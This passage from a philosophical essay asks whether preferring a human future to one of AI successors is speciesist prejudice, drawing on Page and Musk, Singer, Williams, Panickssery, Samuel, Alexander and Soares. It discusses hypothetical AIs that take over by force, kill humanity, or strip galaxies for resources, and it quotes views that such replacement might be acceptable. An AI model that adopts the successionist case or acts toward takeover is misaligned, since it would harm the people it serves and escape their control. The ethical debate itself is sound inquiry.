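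The man can't list everything he likes about the forest, and whatever he leaves out may disappear. The parable's author thinks people face the same problem when they choose a scientific word for what makes the universe valuable. On one standard definition, complexity is greatest in random noise. Entropy is greatest in a thin cloud of gas, and its opposite is greatest when everything is frozen and still. The author suspects that "intelligence" avoids this problem only because nobody can define it mathematically.

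Legg and Hutter defined intelligence mathematically. A universe that maximised their formula would contain as much machinery as possible for predicting and collecting reward in every environment a computer could simulate. The formula doesn't include friends, jokes or anyone's enjoyment of the reward. A machine that pursued it might resemble Yudkowsky's unfeeling discoverer.

If intelligence is one of the four goods in the earlier calculation, a world devoted entirely to it has half the possible value if goods add up and none if they multiply. Spending 97% of the resources on intelligence and 1% on each of the others raises the total substantially if goods add up, from 1.00 to 1.28. If they multiply, this world has only about 0.025% of the value of an even split. In either case, someone who ranks intelligence highest but also values other things has good reason to oppose maximising it.

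Critics of the parable complain that plastic plants make the successionist too easy to refute. One of them points out that American forests are already much poorer than they were 500 years ago. Loggers have cut down 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. The critic imagines a forest that really would be better. Its trees are as big as redwoods and have natural handholds for climbing. Some grow peaches and others walnuts. Glowing mushrooms light the paths at night, nothing bites, and the bears and wolves never attack anyone.

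Many people would love to visit this forest, so the parable fails if it is supposed to show that nobody could improve on what we have. Another reader couldn't see what the man in the woods was defending, unless he thought that every forest should stay exactly as it is. But the critic made the forest better in many ways at once, chosen by asking what people enjoy about forests, and nobody could have designed it by maximising greenness. The same critic imagines someone in the future who would rather leave the world to an AI than to biological children, but that AI is compassionate, poetic and able to act on its own initiative as well as intelligent.

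The critic also wouldn't replace every forest on Earth with the new one, because variety is valuable too. People could plant one and walk around in it for a few years to find out what they had forgotten to ask for, but they couldn't do that with a successor that had already replaced them.

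## Is it a prejudice to prefer human values?

Frankena's list was written by a human and consists of things that humans enjoy and admire. Someone who welcomes machine successors can therefore say that anyone who wants those things to survive is just favouring their own kind. Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of this.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes an argument he witnessed between Page and Musk at a party in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Page held that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that the result was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why he was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk a "specieist", which Tegmark explains as someone who looks down on a life form just because it runs on silicon instead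 of carbon.

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk gave the later date when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". He was accusing the company of betraying its founding mission, so this story of its origins suited his case.

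In Tegmark's account, Musk asked what the machines would do, but Page accused him of judging them by what they were made of.

### The charge as an argument

According to *Science and Speciesism*, the philosopher Peter Singer took the word "speciesism" from the animal campaigner Richard Ryder and used it in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. In *Ethics across species boundary*, Singer defines it as "a bias or prejudice towards members of our own species" and against members of others. He argues that all sentient beings, meaning those that can feel, have interests, and that we should give those interests equal consideration regardless of species. This doesn't require treating all beings the same. A pig has no interest in voting, but it does have an interest in avoiding pain, and in Singer's view its pain counts as much as similar pain in a person.

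Applied to machines, the argument goes like this:

1. Similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
2. A being's species, or the material its mind runs on, makes no difference to that weight.
3. So it is a prejudice to give a machine's interests less weight because the machine isn't human.
4. Musk prefers a human future to a future of machines.
5. So Musk is prejudiced.

The last step follows only if Musk's preference rests on species or material, and he might have had other reasons. The argument also applies only to machines that have interests, which for Singer means machines that can feel. Over dinner that evening, Page told Tegmark that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. Consciousness may not affect how dangerous a machine is, since a driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. But it must matter to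 whether preferring humans is a prejudice, because by Singer's standard a machine that feels nothing has no interests to neglect.

### Bodies, living people and traits

Someone who sides with Musk might prefer human bodies, the interests of people now alive, or traits such as humour and friendship.

The charge of prejudice is most convincing against a preference for biological bodies. Suppose an old friend moved her mind onto a computer chip and went on teasing you about the same things. If you decided that her pain no longer mattered because she ran on silicon, you would be showing the prejudice Page complained about.

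A preference for people now alive has little to do with their species. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a consistent utilitarian has no inherent reason to prefer a future dominated by humans to one dominated by AIs. Its author still thinks that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive when it happened. The same concern would apply to conscious robots if humans wanted to scrap them and build something better.

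Someone who values humour and friendship wherever they occur would choose a galaxy of funny, affectionate robots over one full of cold and humourless people. The objection to ranking intelligence highest requires only this preference, so an affectionate robot could also raise it against a paperclip maximiser.

A critic may answer that the bias has only moved, since people chose humour and friendship because people have them. But people also have intelligence, and more of it than any other animal. If a value's human origin discredits it, then intelligence is discredited along with friendship. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams makes a similar point about people who think it simply better that culture and intelligence should flourish. He writes that if evolution has produced anything spectacular, it is the variety of insects, so it is unclear why humans should be the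 winners.

### Whether ranking by intelligence is a bias too

Suppose two patients are in equal pain and there is one dose of painkiller left. One patient is a professor of physics and the other never learned to read. Giving the dose to the professor because she is cleverer would violate Singer's principle of equal consideration, since the dose would relieve the other patient's pain just as much. That principle, the basis for calling someone "speciesist", therefore also rules out ranking interests by intelligence.

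Williams quotes Singer as saying that killing humans is usually worse than killing other animals because of mental powers such as self-awareness, rationality and a moral sense. This view already has hard consequences for some people. Someone with severe dementia is an "ex-person" in the terminology of Michael Tooley, whose definition of a person Singer accepts.

Under Schwitzgebel's threshold, a superintelligence would have no higher standing than a person. Anyone who wants to rank it above people needs a sliding scale, on which standing rises with intelligence. But on that scale a gifted person also outranks an ordinary one, and a clever pig may outrank a newborn baby.

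Robert Nozick used the sliding scale to argue against people who eat meat. If we may eat animals because they are less intelligent than us, then aliens who are more intelligent than us by the same margin may eat us. Williams thinks meat-eaters may be able to reply that what matters is an animal's level of understanding, not how far it falls below ours. Such a threshold would protect people from a superintelligence as well as from the aliens.

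Someone who ranks worlds by intelligence, rather than individuals, can avoid saying that anybody counts for less. But they would still have to think the world is better if parents have gifted children instead of children with learning disabilities, even if both sets of children would be equally happy and kind.

### Williams's defence of a human point of view

Williams denies that favouring human beings is a prejudice. People who call it one often suppose that it involves a claim that humans matter more to the universe. Williams thinks that nothing matters to the universe. He sees the idea of a cosmic point of view as left over from a religious picture of the world, and without that idea there is no test of cosmic importance for human beings to pass or fail. They are important to us, which is enough reason to favour them. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help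 without first asking how clever or self-aware they are.

If this is right, it also undermines Sutton's request that people take "the point of view of the universe". The phrase comes from Henry Sidgwick, whom Singer draws on. But Sidgwick used it with an apology, and utilitarians don't need it. They need only argue that your pain is as bad for you as mine is for me, so I need a reason to count mine for more.

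Williams also thinks that racism works differently from a preference for human beings. When racists had to justify themselves, "he's white" was not enough, so they made up falsehoods about the intellect or morals of other people. People who say "it's a human being" don't add a further justification, and many of the real differences between humans and animals, such as literature, play no part in their thinking. Williams then asks Singer why self-awareness should be morally relevant when being human is not. Singer could answer that we value self-awareness, but we value human beings too. If he answers instead that the universe is better for containing self-awareness, he is relying on the cosmic point of view again.

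Utilitarians sometimes recommend the outlook of an ideal observer who takes in all the suffering in the world impartially. Williams replies that a moment of this outlook would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. His reply works against an observer who notices only suffering, but one who also took in every creature's pleasure might want to keep the planet.

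*A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against several objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and that he ignores how arbitrary species membership is. The second objection has some force. If you learned that your closest friend of twenty years came from another planet and only looked human, you would be astonished, but you would probably not care about her less. That suggests much of what feels like loyalty to the species is loyalty to those we share a life with.

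Williams's argument also fits animals better than it fits machines. He says that the only moral question about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't argue back. A white man who thought the same about black people would already be prejudiced. But Williams adds that intelligent visitors from space would raise a new kind of question, since they could argue back. A superintelligence could also argue back.

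### Panickssery's open preference

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humans because she prefers her own kind, a preference she describes as hardwired and compares to preferring her family. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she objects to philosophies that imply she should want to. She does not try to show that humans have special value, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans.

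In the discussion below the post, one commenter replies that they have a hardwired preference too, for hurting people who vigorously oppose them, and that they work hard to suppress it. Their example suggests that a preference isn't justified just because it is instinctive. Another reader answers that people can give up outdated instincts that get in the way of what they want and keep the rest. Love of family usually survives such reflection, and love of humanity may as well, although it could conflict with wanting a world that has room for conscious machines.

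A father may save his own child from a river before someone else's, but his love for his child does not entitle him to push the other one in. By the same reasoning, Panickssery's preference could justify people's refusal to build their successors, but it would not justify tormenting conscious machines that already existed. Refusing to build a machine also differs from ordinary discrimination because it leaves no victim. A total utilitarian would answer that the happiness the machine would have had still counts.

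Panickssery's preference isn't really about bodies either. She accepts that humans evolved from apes and would accept further change, as long as each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. She contrasts this with a planet where chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. She might even accept a very fast computer simulation of human evolution if the people in it were real and lived full lives. A long enough chain of small changes could lead almost anywhere, so she seems to care more about how the future comes about than about what its inhabitants are like.

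### Value to someone

Sigal Samuel, the journalist who attended the worthy successor symposium, thinks successionists ask the wrong question when they look for a more valuable species. She writes in Vox that value is "always value to someone", not value from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to humans. Her view is close to Williams's, but she puts more weight on change. She points out that farming reshaped our jaws and that we can't expect people to look the same in a million years. She therefore thinks a humanism that tries to preserve people exactly as they are can't help them decide which changes to accept.

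Her claim could mean that a thing has value only if it is good for some being whose life can go well or badly. A galaxy of paperclips with nobody in it would then have no value, which is a reason to reject it that doesn't depend on being human. Her claim could also mean that a thing has value for anyone who wants it. The paperclips would then be valuable to the paperclip maximiser, if we count the machine as someone, and the claim would show only that people and the machine want different things.

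On the impartial view, only experiences count, no matter who has them. Like the first reading, this view implies that a world without feeling is worthless, but it differs from Samuel's view on how much it matters that the people are us.

### The alien fleet and the two stories

Three cases from *Should The Future Be Human?* help separate these views: Scott Alexander's alien fleet, his galaxy of artistic robots and his galaxy of paperclips. In the robot case, humans either stay on Earth or peacefully die out, and the robots remember them fondly. The table assumes that the humans die out. Some of its answers are inferences, because the writers did not discuss all of these cases.

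| View | Alien fleet | Artistic robots | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams: loyalty to humanity | Fight | A loss for humans | Fight |
| Panickssery: preference for her own kind | Fight | Don't choose it | Fight |
| Samuel: value is value to someone | Fight | Good for the robots, but nobody human is left | Bad for people, good for nobody |
| Only experience counts | Depends on the totals | Perhaps better than a human future | Worthless |

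The alien fleet is the hardest case for the impartial view. Suppose eight billion people have 10 units of wellbeing each, a total of 80 billion, and the aliens would replace them with 20 billion equally happy aliens, raising the total to 200 billion. If the two species couldn't share the planet or go elsewhere, someone who cared only about the total would have to let the aliens win. Williams anticipated this problem when he imagined benevolent aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He thought that people who rely on universal principles might have to agree with the aliens, and he wrote that the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

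But people with a bad cause can ask that question too. Suppose the fleet came from Earth and its crew planned to exterminate a peaceful, conscious species. If loyalty to humanity were all that mattered, we should side with the crew. Williams could reply that compassion for other creatures is also part of being human, and he does say this about animals. For that reply to count against the crew, compassion would have to outweigh loyalty to humanity.

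Alexander's answer applies to both fleets. He thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. In his view, the victims have rights to life, liberty and property, whoever they are, and an attacker who ignores those rights is less superior than it thinks.

The paperclip story seems easy for the impartial view because the machine feels nothing. Suppose instead that the maximiser is conscious and takes intense pleasure in every paperclip. Someone who counts only pleasure has to call its galaxy a great success, while a pluralist would still count the loss of friendship, art and jokes against it. They disagree about what makes a life good, and neither has to appeal to species.

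### Which successors might be welcome

Alexander would be more willing to accept machines as successors if they met certain conditions, and he doubts that any of them comes automatically with intelligence:

- They are conscious. Perhaps any mind clever enough to outcompete us would be, but it is also possible that only a few kinds of information processing produce experience.
- They are separate individuals. Millions of copies of a language model already run at once, but working together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation.
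- They have art, philosophy and curiosity. Music, for example, may be an accident of how human brains work, so a machine might have none.
- They don't take over by force.

The alien fleet might meet all the conditions about what the successors are like and still fail the last one, which is about what they do to us. Alexander thinks that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate, and that neither will happen by default.

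Some people would accept a successor only as a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction. But if a virus or climate change were about to end humanity anyway, they think a successor that could preserve that value and hand it down might be useful. Panickssery agrees that this would be worth trying if extinction were nearly inevitable.

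Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about the values of nonhumans, though their wish to stop the development of superintelligence may make them seem the likeliest people to deserve Page's insult. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of their online supplement, they write that the welfare of a mind matters to them even if the mind runs on transistors and has values nothing like ours. They think humanity should build superintelligence one day, and they would hate to see people enslave machines that could think and feel. They also say that a future locked into the values of the 21st century would be dystopian.

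Some people who welcome strange minds still reject most of the goals a superintelligence might have, because they think most possible minds wouldn't welcome strange minds in return. A machine that wanted every star for itself, for example, would leave no room for other civilisations, human or alien. These people might tolerate such a mind as one inhabitant of a varied universe, with safeguards, but not as the ruler of that universe.

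Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer is relieved that an AI's goals will probably be complicated, because he values complexity. The AI then burns every living thing for fuel, including alien children around other stars, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets say the same thing, so the shows are very complex, but they have no audience. The AI never felt anything, and it took itself apart long ago to save resources.

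### Where the two camps still part

The two sides disagree much less once someone describes a successor in detail. Few people on either side want the puppet shows. Faggella wants consciousness to continue, and a commenter in *There are two moral worldviews* who has followed Beff Jezos's arguments reports that he expects machines that feel and would be unhappy with a future that had none. On the other side, Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares could all welcome a galaxy of artistic robots that had harmed nobody.

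The largest remaining disagreement is about what will happen if people hurry to build superintelligence. Page thought that free digital minds would almost certainly turn out well, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to leave the galaxies lifeless. Calling an opponent prejudiced doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what machines will do.

These writers also have real disagreements about value. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Sutton asking whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all, and calling it arrogant to think that our form should last forever. They and Alexander would consider the killing an atrocity however good the AIs' art was. Panickssery would object to humans ending up with no descendants, even if no one was killed.

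One reader of her post proposes giving people with ordinary values everything within a billion light years, and giving the rest to those who want to transform the universe. If we could reach 10 billion light years, as another reader suggests, the first group would have only a thousandth of the volume, but that is still far more than they could want. Someone replies that people with ordinary values don't want to risk everything they care about now for somebody else's small chance of utopia. Some disagreements are also about what happens in the other side's territory. One commenter says that filling one part of the universe with vegans doesn't make up for factory farms in another.

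A choice between two kinds of successor would show whether someone ranks intelligence highest. Both kinds are conscious and peaceful, and let humans live undisturbed on Earth. The first is brilliant but solitary and never laughs. The second is only somewhat cleverer than we are, but has close friends and a good sense of humour. Someone could choose the second without being a speciesist, as Page accused Musk of being, because neither kind is human.
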